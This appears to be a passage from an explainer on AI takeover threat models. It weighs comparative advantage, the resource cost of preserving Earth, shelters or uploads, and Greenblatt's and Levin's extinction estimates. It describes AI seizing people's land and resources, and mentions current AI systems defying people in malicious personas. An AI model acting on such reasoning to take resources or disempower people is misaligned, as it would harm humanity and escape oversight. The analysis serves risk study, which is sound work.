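Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with the food they wanted, and Freedonia saves an hour while Sylvania saves five. This works because Sylvania gives up only 1.5 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Freedonia would give up 2.25.

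The example counts hours of work but not land. Suppose Freedonia has almost unlimited robot labor but has run out of fields. It can still trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. If it seized Sylvania instead, its robots could make all 45 hot dogs there, and it would keep its buns. The law of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it compares trade only with not trading.

Yudkowsky attributes this to an assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing. A horse can still pull a cart, and under comparative advantage there is some task it should do, but that work may be worth less than its hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages. The law determines who should do which job to produce the most, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will be enough to live on.

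In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, where computers can do all the work that growth depends on, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. People still earn wages, but labour's share of total income approaches zero.

If the 200-square-metre plot under the Michigan house were covered in solar panels, it would supply an average of about 7 kilowatts, enough to run several of today's AI chips day and night. If those chips do more useful work than the family who live there, an indifferent AI gains by replacing the family. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that AI would do more useful work than people in nearly every job. They note that in chess, a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone.

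The family is safer if something already stops the AI from taking the plot. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day. An AI much better at making them would try to seize the person's resources even if it had only a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding. If those resources were protected well enough, the AI would trade with the person instead, but the prospect of trade adds no protection. A superintelligence able to act without anyone's consent faces no such barrier.

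### Saving the people and losing the cities

If a small motive were enough for an AI to spare people, they would probably survive without any say in what happened to the world. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that they might be treated decently. Farm animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, while a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to make them suffer. That is a fair reason not to expect cruelty, but it doesn't suggest that the AI would leave people a town to live in.

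An AI could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would need to leave them where they are. Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take under a billionth of an AI's resources, and shelters would take even less. He thinks the option needing the fewest resources would be to scan people's brains and run them as *uploads*, or computer emulations, which might take about a trillionth. On Christiano's scale, an AI willing to spend $100,000 a year could save the cities, while one willing to spend $100 could keep people alive only as uploads.

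In the comments on the post, Greenblatt described how an AI might keep people in shelters. It would expand at full speed until it could build them, slow down while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. He thought this would take less than a year and probably less than a month. He thought sparing the Earth and growing mainly in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and by less than three years at most. Giving people a star a few decades later would set the AI back so little by comparison that he ignored it.

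He also said there that scanning everyone would cause a delay similar to moving them into shelters, because the AI has to collect the people either way. This is hard to reconcile with his guess that the AI might give up a thousand times as much by preserving the Earth as by uploading people. If scanning or sheltering everyone takes a month and preserving the whole Earth causes a year's delay, the AI gives up only about twelve times as much by preserving the Earth. A motive strong enough to save the people would then have a decent chance of saving the cities too.

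One commenter thought an AI would never keep people in their bodies. If turned into ideal computers, the matter needed to house one person comfortably could do as many calculations in a second as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years. This is a smaller version of the galaxy argument. But at the commenter's allowance of 8 tonnes per person, housing everyone would use only about two parts in 100 trillion of the mass of the planets. Greenblatt asked whether humans would treat aliens this way if the aliens wanted to stay on their own planet, and thought they wouldn't.

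It also matters whether uploads count as survivors. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't agree to it and wouldn't accept it after thinking it over. Many people would find the idea of being uploaded more frightening than dying. Greenblatt also counts a stored copy that is never run as a death, though he expects an AI that bothered to make copies to run them, since that would take so few resources.

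An AI that also cared about animals would have to protect much more than shelters could hold. A commenter pointed out that whales and chimpanzees need working ecosystems, so sparing everyone would seem to take far more resources. Such an AI might preserve most of the Earth. Towns might survive as a result, or the AI might clear them to make room for the animals.

### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt is one of the few people to have published estimates of how likely each step is. His 2025 estimates, in Redwood Research's post, all assume that AIs have already taken over against their developers' intentions. He calls the post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

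| Step | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motive isn't enough | 20% |
| AIs have a motive and it is enough | about 70% |
| Industrial growth kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial growth kills everyone | 15% |
| AIs want people dead, or changed beyond recognition, and everyone dies | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industrial growth doesn't | 5% |
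| Extinction from any of these causes | about 25% |
| Average share of people who die | about 50% |

The third row is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. The 0.8 reflects a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, rival AIs are racing, or the AI never acts on the motive. Greenblatt also allows a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. This cuts the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which lowers the danger from industry to his estimate of 25%.

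The last row is an average across possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. It combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance of outcomes in which about 35% of people die on average. Those outcomes range from almost no deaths to billions.

He later became a little less optimistic. In the comments, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one part in 10 billion of its resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that trade with others would provide the incentive, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance that at least one would hold would be about 84%, almost the same as before. But he agrees that they are connected, because in a world where AIs aren't naturally kind, fewer buyers are probably kind too. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial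 growth kills more than half of humanity to 35%.

The result depends most on the first step, the chance that an AI has even a small motive to leave people alone. Greenblatt's calculation puts this at 85%, but the reader who went through the sources one by one put it at 10 to 15%. With that lower figure, the calculation gives people only about a one in ten chance of surviving the growth of industry. Two people who agree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity can therefore disagree completely about whether humanity will survive. Both estimates of the motive are judgements, with no experiment to support them.

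John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI on LessWrong, published a reply to Greenblatt in 2026. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

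Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly complete extinction, with little in between. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but not violent enough to kill them all. He also thinks people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

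The argument about people fighting back is strong for an AI that is still taking over. It is weaker for one that has already won and can watch everybody, because that AI could move people into shelters without fearing them. The plane crash comparison is also weaker in that case, because it treats the number of deaths as a matter of how hard the blow is, while an AI with a small reason to spare people would try to keep the number down.

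Levin's other objection is more troubling for Christiano's whole approach. When current AI systems defy people, he writes, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious character, and haven't calculated what they stand to gain. A superintelligence with the same fault might destroy humanity even if doing so left it much worse off. Whether sparing people took a billionth of its resources or a trillionth would hardly affect its decision.

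Greenblatt and Levin both estimate deaths. If an AI moved everyone safely into shelters and then took apart every city on Earth, Greenblatt would count no deaths, and Levin would class this as an outcome that kills fewer than 1% of people.
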